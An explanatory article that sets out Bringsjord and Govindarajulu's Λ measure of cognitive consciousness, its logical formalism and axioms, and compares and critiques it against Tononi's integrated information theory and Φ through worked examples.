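# Lambda (Λ), Bringsjord and Govindarajulu's Measure of Cognitive Consciousness, Compared with Integrated Information Theory's Phi (Φ)

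## Two senses of consciousness and the origin of Λ

Λ is a proposed measure of how conscious an agent is, in a sense of "conscious" that leaves out feeling. Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, who work on logic and artificial intelligence at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, devised it in 2017. To apply it, one writes down what an agent believes, knows, intends and desires at a given moment as logical formulas, then records how complex those formulas are. The result is a table of numbers rather than a single score. The agent can be a person, an animal, a machine or even a fictional character. *Introducing Λ for Measuring Cognitive Consciousness* (2019) credits Edgar Allan Poe's detective Dupin with a high level of cognitive consciousness because he reasons about what a criminal believes about the beliefs of the police.

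In *The Theory of Cognitive Consciousness, and Λ (Lambda)* (2020), Bringsjord and Govindarajulu argue that Λ and its accompanying theory of cognitive consciousness (TCC) are better than Φ (phi) and integrated information theory (IIT), the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's account of consciousness. They wrote in 2019 that a machine with a high level of cognitive consciousness is a powerful machine, and they expected Λ to make the power of AI systems rigorously measurable. But Tononi designed Φ to measure experience, which Λ ignores by design, so the two measures may not compete at all, depending on what each side means by "consciousness."

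### Three things called consciousness

Phenomenal consciousness is having experiences, such as the taste of a red Burgundy, which is Bringsjord and Govindarajulu's example. A creature has it if there is something it is like to be that creature. In *On a Confusion About a Function of Consciousness* (1995), the philosopher Ned Block distinguished it from what he called access consciousness. A mental state is access-conscious when its content is available for reasoning and for guiding speech and action. Block gives the example of a person deep in conversation who realises at noon that a drill has been running outside. In Block's view, the person was phenomenally conscious of the noise all along but became access-conscious of it only at noon, when they could mention it or close the window.

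Cognitive consciousness is Bringsjord and Govindarajulu's own term for knowing, believing, intending, desiring, perceiving, fearing and communicating, taken "only structurally and computationally speaking", with no reference to how any of it feels. In their example, each of them believes that the reader believes that they believe that Palo Alto is in California. Only the nesting of these beliefs matters, whether or not a feeling of conviction accompanies them.

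Cognitive consciousness is closer to access consciousness than to phenomenal consciousness, and outsiders have sometimes equated it with access consciousness. The reviewer of *The Bloomsbury Companion to the Philosophy of Consciousness* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews described the first published version of the axioms as an attempt to axiomatize access consciousness. But Block's notion concerns what a content is available for inside a mind, and even simple contents qualify, such as the noise of a drill. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu focus on the logical form of the attitudes themselves, and they give more credit for more elaborate form.

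Neither author denies that phenomenal consciousness exists. In the 2019 paper they say they have no doubt that it has great practical value, but that it is hard to say what that value is and even harder to formalise it. Bringsjord had argued in 2007 that an honest engineer would have to turn down a billion dollars offered for a robot with real experiences. They think cognitive consciousness is the part of the subject that a logician can work on.

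### What Φ measures

Tononi, who proposed IIT in 2004, takes the opposite approach. In a 2017 talk summarised in Rushby and Sanchez's *Technology and Consciousness* (2018), Tononi argued that one cannot start from matter and get consciousness out of it, but one can start from experience and ask what sort of physical system could account for it. So IIT begins with axioms, statements about features that every experience supposedly has. From each axiom Tononi and colleagues draw a postulate, a condition that a physical system must meet to be conscious. IIT 4.0, published in 2023, starts with the statement that experience exists. Its physical counterpart is that to exist is to have cause-effect power, the ability to affect and be affected. Five further pairs of axiom and postulate follow.

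| Name | Axiom: every experience... | Postulate: the physical system must... |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intrinsicality | exists for its subject, not for an onlooker | have causes and effects within itself |
| Information | is this specific experience and no other | single out, by its present state, a specific cause and effect |
| Integration | is one whole, not several separate experiences | do so as a whole, so that no division into parts leaves its causes and effects intact |
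| Exclusion | has definite contents and borders | have definite borders too: among overlapping candidates, only the most integrated one counts |
| Composition | has an inner structure | contain subsets with causes and effects of their own, which together form a structure |

IIT and TCC use the word "axiom" for quite different things. IIT's axioms are statements about what experience is like, and checking them requires reflecting on one's own experience. TCC's axioms are formulas in a formal logic.

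Many readers are unconvinced by IIT's step from axioms to postulates. Rushby and Sanchez, whose sketch of IIT is not hostile, remark that it is not obvious why a high Φ should correspond to consciousness. One can accept that experience feels unified and still doubt that a unified network of causes must feel like anything.

The calculation is easiest to see in a very small system, such as one with two units, A and B, that are each either on or off. At every time step, each unit copies the state the other just had. In this example, both are now on.

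The first step is to find the system's causes and effects. Both units must have been on a moment ago, because no other past state leads to the present one, and both will be on at the next tick. The present state therefore determines one of four possible past states and one of four possible future states.

Next, cut the system. A cut in IIT has a direction: it replaces the influence of one part on another with random noise and may leave the reverse influence alone. Cut the connection from B to A, and A's next state becomes a coin toss. The probability that both units will be on at the next tick drops from 1 to 1/2. IIT measures the damage by the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

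log₂(1 ÷ ½) = 1 bit

The same cut also loses one bit of information about causes, since A's present state no longer carries any information about B's past. Cutting the connection from A to B loses the same amount. In general, one tries every way of dividing the system and finds the cut that loses the least information, after adjusting for the number of connections each cut severs. The information lost in that cut is the system's integrated information. It is above zero in the loop because every possible cut loses some information.

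Removing one wire leaves a one-way chain, in which B still copies A but A takes its state from outside the pair. Cutting B's influence on A changes nothing, since B had none. The least damaging cut therefore has no effect, and the pair's integrated information is zero, even though A controls B completely. The same is true of a longer chain, or a wide network in which signals only travel forward, however clever its output. This is why feedback matters so much in IIT, and why we cannot determine a system's Φ from its behaviour.

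In IIT 4.0, small φ denotes this whole-system quantity, and capital Φ denotes a sum over the causes and effects of all the subsets inside the system. A system with zero φ does not qualify for Φ, so either quantity distinguishes the loop from the chain.

The example also helps in assessing an advantage that Bringsjord and Govindarajulu claimed for Λ in 2019. They called Λ "non-binary" because, they argued, an agent under Φ either is or is not conscious, while cognitive consciousness comes in fine degrees. But one system can also have more Φ than another. IIT is all-or-nothing only in distinguishing zero Φ from any amount above zero. Bringsjord has since correctly described Φ as a measure of the level of phenomenal consciousness, which removes this contrast with Λ.

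IIT is a leading but bitterly disputed theory of consciousness. The Cogitate Consortium (2025), in *Adversarial Testing of Global Neuronal Workspace and Integrated Information Theories of Consciousness*, recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images, to test predictions that supporters of the two theories had agreed on beforehand. Activity towards the back of the cortex lasted as long as the image did, as IIT's supporters expected, but the sustained synchrony they had also predicted within that region did not appear. Some predictions of the rival theory, which holds that a content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, also failed. In the same year, a large group of researchers signing as "IIT-Concerned" argued in *Nature Neuroscience* that IIT is unscientific because nobody could test its core claims even in principle, and Tononi and colleagues replied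 in the same journal. IIT has also inspired a clinical method in which researchers send a magnetic pulse into the brain and measure how complex the response is. According to Rushby and Sanchez, this method reliably distinguishes waking from sleep and anaesthesia. It is a stand-in for Φ, which nobody can compute for a whole brain. Experiments like these do not test Λ directly, because one calculates Λ from a logical description of an agent's attitudes and not from its brain.

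### The summer of 2017

Λ came out of an argument about Φ. In the summer of 2017, SRI International, a research institute in Menlo Park, California, held eight workshops on technology and consciousness to assess whether a machine could be conscious. Bringsjord spoke at several of them. Before that argument, at the first of the six specialised sessions, on philosophy, he had already urged anyone who wanted powerful machines to study "human-level cognitive consciousness" in particular.

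The third specialised session, on neuroscience and cognitive science, included talks by Bringsjord, Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch, IIT's other prominent advocate. Bringsjord discussed *Darwin's Mistake*, a 2008 article by Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli, which argues that a sharp break separates human from animal cognition. Bringsjord offered a partial formalisation of their case, applied it to experiments in which animals had to solve problems, and concluded that research on consciousness should aim at the human level. Koch argued almost exactly the opposite, saying that phenomenal experience does not require language, self-consciousness or long-term memory, and that the brains of humans and other animals are remarkably alike. Tononi presented IIT.

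Their exchange is known mainly from Bringsjord's side. According to the acknowledgements of the 2019 paper, Λ was invented "immediately after" Bringsjord's "spirited objections to Φ" and the debate with Tononi and Koch that followed. A footnote adds that Tononi and Koch had stressed to Bringsjord in conversation that, by Φ, even lower animals are conscious. Rushby and Sanchez, who wrote up the workshops a year later using another participant's notes as well, record no dispute in their summary of the session. They report that both discussion groups at that session, which Tononi and Koch attended, judged Φ a promising or reasonable test of consciousness. Opinion was less favorable at the next session, on computation and logic, which Bringsjord attended but Tononi and Koch did not. One group there split the subject into "Big C", phenomenal consciousness, and "Little C", cognitive consciousness.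 Many of its members thought Φ inadequate for Big C, and the group agreed that machines could achieve Little C.

Bringsjord gave a fuller version of the objection in a 2024 podcast interview, Mind Matters' *Consciousness Conundrum*. In his example, one household robot has separate modules for cooking and laundry, built by separate teams, and another has a general system that shares information across all its chores. Bringsjord said that advocates of IIT would have to call the second robot more conscious, whereas most reasonable people would say that neither is conscious.

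This is a loose account of IIT. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory requires "physical, not merely functional, integration", so redesigning the software on the same computer need not raise Φ. Rushby and Sanchez also report that Tononi and Koch, writing two years before the workshops, held that conventional computers are equivalent to one-way networks and therefore denied machine consciousness. Both robots might then score zero or close to it. The intuition behind the example still applies to IIT, though. Bringsjord thinks it absurd that wiring alone could make a thing conscious when nothing it does justifies calling it conscious, and IIT does imply that the right wiring is enough.

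### From axioms to a measure

The axioms became public before the measure did. At the computation session, Bringsjord presented CA, a system of eleven axioms for human-level cognitive consciousness. In 2018 he followed it with *Toward Axiomatizing Consciousness*, a chapter written with Paul Bello and Govindarajulu for *The Bloomsbury Companion to the Philosophy of Consciousness*. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews found the attempt interesting but complained that terrible printing made it impossible to see what the system looked like.

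Λ first appeared in a short 2019 symposium paper, presented as a work in progress. The paper gives only part of the definition, in an appendix labeled as a draft. It also names two programs that were meant to apply the theory in machines. ShadowProver proves theorems in the authors' logics, and Spectra makes plans in them. The 27-page 2020 article in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence and Consciousness* gives the full statement and expands CA to twelve axioms.

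The direct comparison with IIT came last, in a chapter with Govindarajulu as first author, *Can Consciousness Be Explained by Integrated Information Theory or the Theory of Cognitive Consciousness?* It appeared in Menuge, Krouse and Marks's collection *Minding the Brain* (2023), published by the press of the Discovery Institute, a think tank best known for promoting intelligent design. The institute also produces the Mind Matters podcast, which announced the book in September 2023 under a headline stating its conclusion, *The Mind is More than the Brain*. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu contributed a second chapter, which argues that mathematical objects are non-physical and that people therefore are too. The definition of Λ does not depend on that conclusion, so a materialist could also calculate it.

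## The logical language and the twelve axioms

Λ scores an agent by the form of its attitudes. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu write those attitudes in a cognitive calculus, a formal logic with symbols for attitudes and rules for reasoning with them. Their main machine example uses the deontic cognitive event calculus, or DCEC ("deontic" means "to do with duty"). *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) gives its grammar and rules. CA, the axiom system for cognitive consciousness, is a separate set of principles, also written in a cognitive calculus.

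### Building a formula

Suppose Ann looks out of the window at noon and sees rain. DCEC has a non-mental core, the event calculus, for describing how the world changes over time. In that core, rain is a "fluent", a condition that can hold at one time and not at another:

Holds(raining, noon)

To turn this into a belief, one puts the operator B in front and fills in three slots, for the agent, the time and the statement:

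B(ann, noon, Holds(raining, noon))

Ann believes at noon that it is raining at noon. The two times can differ, since Ann may also believe at noon that it will rain at six. The third slot accepts any formula, including one that already begins with an operator, so Ben's belief about Ann's belief is:

B(ben, noon, B(ann, noon, Holds(raining, noon)))

The other operators work similarly. In the table, a is an agent, t a time, and f a fluent. The letters φ (phi) and χ (chi) stand for any statements, and φ here is unrelated to IIT's Φ.

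| Formula | Reading |
| --- | --- |
| P(a, t, φ) | a perceives at t that φ |
| K(a, t, φ) | a knows at t that φ |
| B(a, t, φ) | a believes at t that φ |
| D(a, t, Holds(f, t′)) | a desires at t that f should hold at time t′ |
| I(a, t, φ) | a intends at t that φ |
| O(a, t, φ, χ) | if φ is the case, a ought at t to bring about χ |
| S(a, b, t, φ) | a tells b at t that φ |
| C(t, φ) | φ is common knowledge at t |

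The operator for duty has an extra slot for the circumstances in which the duty applies. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say this slot blocks the well-known contradictions that arise in simpler logics of "ought".

In this grammar an agent can desire only that a fluent hold, so the language cannot directly express that Ann wants Ben to believe her, although people often have such desires. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu could easily fix this, because they treat DCEC as one member of an extensible family. But nesting raises Λ, so the score for an agent's desires will depend partly on which member of the family one picks.

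### Why the attitudes need a special logic

Ordinary logic lets us replace one name for a thing with another. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use a murder case to show why this fails for knowledge. An investigator knows that the killer is the owner of the knife. Moe owns the knife, but the investigator does not know that Moe is the killer. If "knows" were an ordinary predicate, we could replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and prove that the investigator does know this, which is a contradiction. Logicians call contexts where such swaps fail "intensional", and the operators of DCEC create such contexts.

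ShadowProver, the authors' theorem prover, avoids the error by shadowing. It replaces each attitude formula with a single symbol before passing the problem to a conventional prover, so the conventional prover cannot make substitutions inside the formula. It then alternates between conventional proof and applying the rules for attitudes.

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu include nesting because people use it to predict one another. In their 2019 paper, they cite the false-belief task. In the usual version, a child watches Sally put a marble in a basket and leave the room. Anne then moves the marble to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. A child who answers correctly has a belief about Sally's belief, and children under four or five usually fail. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu attribute much of humanity's power over its environment to cognitive consciousness, which includes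 this ability.

They want "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃) inside attitudes because a logic without them cannot express many ordinary thoughts. Compare two formulas:

K(ann, noon, ∃x Ate(x, cake))

∃x K(ann, noon, Ate(x, cake))

In the first formula, Ann knows that somebody ate the cake but may not know who. In the second, which contains the same symbols, there is a particular person who she knows ate it.

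Thoughts about oneself raise a further difficulty. In *Towards a Computable & Harnessable Model of Consciousness*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine an agent looking at a flower. The agent could think of whoever is seeing the flower under a description, such as being second in height, or as someone it can point to, or simply as "I". All three thoughts may be about the same person, but the agent could believe the first two without realising that it is that person. They propose that any model of consciousness should require a system to distinguish these thoughts, form beliefs about other agents, and, at least under some conditions, think "I see myself seeing a flower" and so on without limit. They also want the model to be "harnessable", meaning that a more conscious system should generally be more useful. This explains why they prefer elaborate attitudes to simple ones, but it is an engineering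 reason. The fact that a mouse's fear is useless to us doesn't make the mouse a weaker candidate for consciousness.

### Meaning from rules

In Bringsjord and Govindarajulu's cognitive calculi, operators for mental verbs such as "believes" get all their meaning from rules of inference. *Cognitive Calculi*, a web page from their laboratory, the RAIR Lab, describes how to build one by taking a standard logic, adding the operators, deleting the part that assigns meanings from outside, and adding rules of inference for the new operators. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu reject the usual approach of explaining belief with possible worlds, in which Ann believes that it is raining if it is raining in every possible world that fits her beliefs.

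The word "and" is a simple example. From "it is raining" and "it is cold" we may infer "it is raining and it is cold", and from the combined statement we may infer either half. Someone who has mastered these inferences arguably understands "and" completely. Likewise, the difference between K and B in DCEC is what we may infer from them. We may infer φ from K(a, t, φ), since nobody can know a falsehood, but not from B(a, t, φ). Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018) write in *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* that giving the semantics "reduces to specifying inference schemata".

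This suits both computers and a theory that sets feeling aside. But the rules only connect attitudes with one another and with statements about the world. They do not determine which state of a brain or a computer is the belief that it is raining, so someone has to decide that before writing any formulas. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord faced a version of this problem in their 2017 work on ethics, where they concede that nobody could verify the intentions of a complete black box, and that asking the machine would mean trusting it to report honestly.

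Here is one of the rules at work. Ann tells Ben at noon that the shop is shut:

S(ann, ben, noon, shut)

The rule for hearers, which the authors label R12, allows the inference:

B(ben, noon, B(ann, noon, shut))

Ben now believes that Ann believes the shop is shut. He does not yet believe it himself. Suppose he also believes that if Ann believes the shop is shut, then it is:

B(ben, noon, B(ann, noon, shut) → shut)

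A separate rule lets agents draw the logical consequences of their beliefs, and it yields B(ben, noon, shut). Trust is thus a separate premise, but sincerity is built into R12, which is a mistake for many conversations. A detective who hears a false alibi does not conclude that the suspect believes it, but Poe's Dupin, one of Bringsjord and Govindarajulu's favourite examples of cognitive consciousness, would have to if he followed R12.

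### Axioms and rules under test

The 2020 article gives the formulas for CA's twelve axioms and comments briefly on each. In the 2019 paper, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu name CA as one of Λ's four foundations but do not list its axioms. The table below therefore gives rules of DCEC rather than CA's axioms, and a counterexample to one of these rules does not by itself refute CA. The rules still matter for Λ because its main example is written in DCEC.

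| Rule | Formula | Plain reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closure | from B(a, t₁, Γ), where Γ proves φ and t₁ ≤ t₂, infer B(a, t₂, φ) | Agents believe everything that follows from their beliefs (the set Γ), at that time and later |
| Perception | C(t, P(a, t, φ) → K(a, t, φ)) | It is common knowledge that whoever perceives something knows it |
| Knowledge and belief | C(t, K(a, t, φ) → B(a, t, φ)) | It is common knowledge that whoever knows something believes it |
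| Truth | from K(a, t, φ) infer φ | What anyone knows is true |
| Duty | from B(a, t, φ), B(a, t, O(a, t, φ, χ)) and O(a, t, φ, χ), infer K(a, t, I(a, t, χ)) | Agents who rightly believe that they have a duty, and that it now applies, know that they intend to fulfil it |

The following objections come from working through the published rules. No critic of Λ has made them in print, though two draw on philosophers writing about minds in general.

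The closure rule causes the most trouble. Its authors admit that normal humans do not draw every consequence of their beliefs, and they offer the rule as an idealisation that fits organisations and strategic actors better. But the rule also makes beliefs permanent, since every statement follows from itself. Suppose Ben believes at noon that the shop will be shut at three. By closure he still believes this at three, when he walks past and sees that the shop is open. By the rules for perception and knowledge, he now also believes that it is open. His beliefs contradict each other, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so by closure Ben believes every statement. Anyone who has ever discovered a mistake breaks this rule, and so do organisations. DCEC would need a way of giving up beliefs, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledged in 2017 that it could not yet handle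 even uncertainty, for which they were developing probabilistic versions.

The perception rule is easier to defend. A straight stick looks bent in water. If Ann perceived that it was bent, she would know that it was bent, and by the rule for truth it would be bent. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu can reply that Ann only seems to perceive that it is bent, just as in ordinary English one cannot see that something is so when it isn't. That reply is fair, but it leaves DCEC with no operator for how things look. An engineer also cannot record a robot's camera reading as a perception without first checking that the reading is correct.

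Most philosophers think that knowing something implies believing it. Colin Radford argued otherwise in 1966 with the example of someone who is sure he has forgotten his history but, when asked for dates, gets many of them right while thinking he is guessing. Perhaps he knows the dates without believing his answers. One can also say that he believes them without realising it, in which case knowledge still implies belief, but people don't always know what they believe.

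That idea is the most doubtful of all, and the duty rule relies on a version of it. Suppose Ann has promised to phone her sister, knows she ought to, and keeps putting it off. The duty rule implies that she intends to phone and knows that she intends to, but it seems quite possible that she does not intend to. The authors have used DCEC to model weakness of will, so they do not assume that agents always do what they should. Under this rule, though, an agent can fail only after forming the intention.

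Peter Carruthers gives a more general reason for doubt in *The Bloomsbury Companion to the Philosophy of Consciousness*, the same volume in which CA first appeared. According to the summary in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Carruthers holds that we learn about our own minds by interpretation, much as we learn about other people's. Someone who pictures a suitcase moving around in a car boot may interpret this as deciding where to put it, when they have only pictured it. If Carruthers is right, we can be wrong about our own decisions and beliefs, and any axiom that made us infallible about them would be false of people. A designer could still build a machine that keeps a perfect record of its own beliefs. That machine would satisfy such an axiom better than any human does, which is awkward for a theory that started from human-level consciousness.

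Bringsjord has also defended a different kind of principle, that consciousness is irreversible. In the abstract SRI printed for his 2017 workshop talk, he argued that consciousness is not computation, because standard computation is provably reversible and consciousness apparently is not. The argument has a gap, because consciousness could be a computation that overwrites its data without keeping the records needed to run backwards. One can redesign any computation to keep those records, but ordinary programs don't keep them.

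### Whether Λ needs the axioms

An agent that breaks CA can still have a Λ score. In the 2019 draft definition, Λ takes an operator and a number that stands for a kind of complexity, and returns the highest complexity of that kind among the agent's attitudes. The definition does not include CA or any test of whether the attitudes are true or consistent. If a woman wrongly believes that her neighbours know that she suspects them, her belief contains three nested attitudes and counts as much as a correct one.

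This leaves the role of CA unclear. If an agent must satisfy the axioms to be cognitively conscious, then a score for an agent that breaks them measures something else, and a demanding axiom could exclude ordinary people. If the axioms describe an ideal agent, Λ applies to everyone, but the axioms play no part in the measurement. The second reading seems better, since Bringsjord and Govindarajulu say that humans fall short of DCEC's ideal of reasoning. On that reading, Λ is not more credible just because TCC has axioms.

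Λ is also a problem for an agent that follows DCEC's rules perfectly, because the score has no upper limit. In DCEC, if φ is common knowledge, then Ann knows that Ben knows that Ann knows φ, and so on to any depth. The perception principle is itself common knowledge, so every agent in the system has knowledge nested to every depth. Getting a finite score requires counting only a limited set of formulas, such as those a machine has actually stored, and ignoring the rest of what the rules imply.

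### Which theory is formal?

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu argue in the 2020 article that TCC has a formal axiomatic theory and that IIT has none. They are right in the logician's sense of a formal theory, which consists of formulas in a precisely defined language, with rules that would let a computer check every proof. IIT's axioms are English sentences about experience, and no such rules lead from them to the postulates.

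But IIT is mathematical. The earlier calculation for the two copying units used an explicit formula, and anyone who applies it to the same system will get the same answer. Scholarpedia's *Integrated information theory* states that the theory aims to derive, for any system of elements in a given state, whether it is conscious, how much, and which experience it is having. CA offers nothing comparable for physical systems. Most of physics is not formal in the logician's sense either. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord themselves cite a 2014 project that used a computer to verify a logical formulation of relativity theory. By then, physicists had been using relativity successfully for about a century.

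IIT is weakest in its foundations. Its supporters take the axioms to be self-evident truths about every possible experience. The philosopher Tim Bayne examined the five axioms of an earlier version of IIT, which included the existence of experience. He asked what each one means, whether it is really axiomatic, and whether it could constrain a theory of consciousness. He concluded that each is either not self-evident or too weak to rule anything out. The table of axioms in the previous section contains examples of both problems. Nobody will deny that every experience is the specific experience it is, but almost any theory can accept that. The claim that every experience has definite borders would exclude some theories, but it is hardly self-evident, since the edge of the visual field, for example, is hard to find. The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Bayne* published commentaries by Hedda Mørch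 and Colin Klein, with a response from Bayne.

Some of the doubts come from people sympathetic to mathematical theories of consciousness. Phillips and Tsuchiya (2024), in *Towards a (meta-)mathematical theory of consciousness*, accept that some aspects of IIT have empirical support but question whether its axioms are necessary. They look for a better account in universal mapping properties, an idea from the branch of mathematics called category theory. Kleiner (2019), in *Mathematical Models of Consciousness*, makes almost the opposite complaint about mathematical models of consciousness in general, which is that researchers have motivated the axioms carefully but not the mathematics.

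Translating IIT's axioms into a logic like DCEC would let a computer check whether the postulates follow from them. This would probably expose missing premises, but it would not show whether the axioms are true of experience. TCC has the same limitation, since ShadowProver can apply the rule for hearers correctly and still derive a false conclusion about what the detective believes.

Adam Barrett and Pedro Mediano made a more technical criticism in 2019, arguing that Φ is not well defined for physical systems in general. They reasoned that if Φ is the amount of consciousness in a system, only one formula for it should be compatible with the axioms, and that formula should give an answer in every case. They described three ways the version of Φ then in use fell short of this. Unlike the two copying units, a brain does not come with predefined on and off states or a fixed time step. IIT 4.0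 has since changed the formula, so the criticism does not automatically apply to it. It is still a more damaging charge than the absence of a formal theory, because it concerns whether there is a definite quantity to measure.

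## How Λ is calculated

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu defined Λ in 2019 as a function that takes an operator and an index and returns a number:

Λ : M × ℕ → ℕ

M is the set of operators, such as B and K, and ℕ is the set of natural numbers, starting from 0. The index selects a kind of complexity, and Λ returns the highest value of that kind. For example, Λ[B, 0] = 2 means the agent's most deeply nested belief has two levels. The draft has four indices.

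| Index | Name | What one counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Intensional depth | Attitudes nested inside one another |
| 1 | Quantificational complexity | Alternating blocks of "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃) |
| 2 | Extensional depth | Layers in the non-mental part of the statement |
| 3 | Time span | The largest difference between the times mentioned |

Index 1 comes from mathematical logic, where a statement with n alternating blocks of quantifiers is Σn if it begins with ∃ ("there exists") and Πn if it begins with ∀ ("for all"). Two "for alls" in a row count as one block, and a statement with no quantifiers scores 0.

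The draft has no explicit rule on whether the outermost attitude counts towards index 0, but one of its examples shows that it does. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu give third-order belief a score of 3, and their Palo Alto example contains three beliefs only if we include the outermost one. They name index 2 without explaining how to count it. In the calculations below, we assume that each predicate or function adds a layer, so "Ann is tall" has depth 1 and "Ann's mother is tall" has depth 2.

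In the 2020 article, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu keep the several dimensions and add a historical person, René Descartes, to the worked cases.

### Two worked examples

The authors' own example is the definition of a limit in calculus. A function f(x) approaches L as x approaches c if one can keep f(x) as close to L as one likes by keeping x close enough to c:

∀ε>0 ∃δ>0 ∀x (0 < |x − c| < δ → |f(x) − L| < ε)

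The limit of f(x) as x approaches c is L if, for every tolerance ε, there is a distance δ such that f(x) is within ε of L for every x within δ of c (other than c itself). This definition has three alternating blocks of quantifiers and begins with ∀, so it is Π3. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu imagine an agent who knows that another agent knows this definition and who has no other attitudes. They give this agent Λ[K, 1] = 3.

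We can fill in the rest of the row ourselves. One piece of knowledge is nested inside another, so Λ[K, 0] = 2. The term f(x) is nested inside a subtraction, which is inside an absolute value, which is inside "less than", so Λ[K, 2] = 4. If both agents have their knowledge at the same moment, Λ[K, 3] = 0. Since DCEC lets us infer belief from knowledge, the row for belief contains the same four numbers.

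For the false-belief task, suppose a child believes that Sally believes that a ball is in some box:

B(child, now, B(sally, now, ∃x (Box(x) ∧ In(ball, x))))

| Entry | Value | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Λ[B, 0] | 2 | The child's belief contains Sally's belief |
| Λ[B, 1] | 1 | There is one block of quantifiers, ∃x |
| Λ[B, 2] | 1 | "Box" and "In" apply directly to x and the ball, with no further layers |
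| Λ[B, 3] | 0 | Both beliefs are about the same moment |

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu hold that solving the task requires "at least basic quantification" inside the nested belief. The nesting does seem necessary, but the quantifier may not be, since in the usual version Sally believes that her marble is in the basket, which contains no quantifier. Perhaps they mean the general beliefs a child uses to solve the task, such as the belief that people who have not seen a thing move think it is still where they left it.

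They also say that Λ explains why children under four or five usually fail, since those children have too little cognitive consciousness. This is close to circular, because we give the younger child a lower score on the basis of that failure. The score can't also explain the failure unless we have other evidence of what the child believes, and that evidence is inconsistent. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-old infants looked longer when an adult reached for a toy in a place where she had no reason to think it was. If that reflects a belief about her belief, Λ[B, 0] is already 2 at that age. Later attempts to repeat such findings have had mixed results.

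### A machine with a moral dilemma

Their main machine example is an agent that applies the doctrine of double effect, a principle for deciding when an act that causes harm is permissible. In the version that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord automated in 2017, the act must not be forbidden in itself, and its good effects must sufficiently outweigh the bad ones. The agent must intend some of the good and none of the harm, and the harm must not be the means of achieving the good.

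The standard example of the doctrine of double effect is a runaway trolley heading for several people. The doctrine can permit diverting it onto a side track where it will kill one person, because the diversion would still save the others if the side track were empty. It doesn't permit pushing someone in front of the trolley to stop it, because that rescue depends on hitting the person. To apply the doctrine, a machine has to represent duties, intentions and beliefs about causes and effects, so it has more kinds of attitude to score than the child in the false-belief task.

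Bringsjord and Govindarajulu published these values for one such agent at one time. A dash means that they gave no value.

| Operator | Index 1 | Index 2 | Index 3 | Index 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B (belief) | 2 | 1 | 1 | ∞ |
| K (knowledge) | 1 | – | – | – |
| O (obligation) | 1 | – | – | – |
| I (intention) | 1 | 1 | – | – |

Most of these numbers are easy to interpret. For example, an intention to save someone on the track contains one "there exists", which would give Λ[I, 1] = 1. The entry Λ[B, 4] = ∞ is harder to interpret, because the appendix to the same paper only goes up to index 3 and the draft definition allows only natural numbers as values. Index 4 might be the number of beliefs the agent could derive, which has no limit under DCEC's rules, but this is a guess.

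The agent reasons about whom it may allow to die, but its highest finite score is 2, which is lower than the 3 for knowing the definition of a limit. The lower score is correct because Λ measures the form of an attitude, not the difficulty or importance of its subject.

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu mention studies which found that humans also use the doctrine. But it would be risky to assume that the machine's table also describes people. In 2006, Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser found that most participants who judged harm as a means to be worse than harm as a side effect could not state that distinction when asked to justify their answers. If people follow a principle they cannot state, it is unclear whether they hold the belief a logician would attribute to them.

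### Descartes and Dupin

In the 2020 article, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu count it as an advantage over IIT that Λ applies to the dead and to fictional characters. Nobody can measure cause and effect in Descartes's brain, but we can still read what he thought. Take his argument that even a powerful deceiver could not make him wrongly believe that he exists. One simple way of writing its conclusion, which is an illustration and not the authors' own formula, is:

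K(descartes, t, B(descartes, t, Exists(descartes)) → Exists(descartes))

Descartes knows that if he believes he exists, then he does. This gives Λ[K, 0] = 2 and Λ[K, 1] = 0. These values are a minimum for Descartes, since Λ takes the highest value among all his attitudes and he surely had more complicated ones, many of which he never wrote down.

Dupin's case is more favorable to Λ. In Poe's "The Purloined Letter", a government minister steals a letter and leaves it in plain view, because he expects the police to search only hidden places. Dupin works this out and finds it. Written out, the belief for which Bringsjord and Govindarajulu credit him is:

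B(dupin, t, B(minister, t, B(police, t, ∃x (Hidden(x) ∧ In(letter, x)))))

Dupin scores 3 for depth on this belief. The minister, who has a belief about what the police believe, scores 2, and the police score 1. The order matches who outwits whom in the story, so depth captures something about strategic intelligence.

But Dupin is fictional, so his score measures only the sentences that Poe wrote or implied. If a novelist wrote that a heroine had a belief with a thousand levels, the heroine would have Λ[B, 0] = 1,000, even though no reader could follow the belief and the novelist could not think it through. With Descartes, the text is evidence about a real mind, and we could be wrong about that mind. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu can accept that an agent who doesn't exist can have a high Λ, because they defined cognitive consciousness by structure alone.

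### Padding a belief

Applying the draft definition to simple cases reveals several problems. Nobody seems to have published those below as objections to Λ.

Suppose Ann believes that it is raining. Her belief contains no quantifiers, so Λ[B, 1] = 0. Now suppose she believes this instead:

raining ∧ ∀x ∃y ∀z (Introduces(x, y, z) ∨ ¬Introduces(x, y, z))

According to the second half, for every person x there is a person y such that, for every person z, either x introduces y to z or x does not. That is true whatever anyone does, so the whole statement is true exactly when it is raining. Yet Λ[B, 1] has risen from 0 to 3, the same value as for the definition of a limit. Adding "and either Ben believes it is snowing or he does not" similarly increases the depth without adding content, raising Λ[B, 0] from 1 to 2.

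Under DCEC's closure rule, an agent that believes "it is raining" also believes the padded statement, because the second follows from the first. The padding can always be made longer, so any DCEC agent with at least one belief has an infinite score on both indices.

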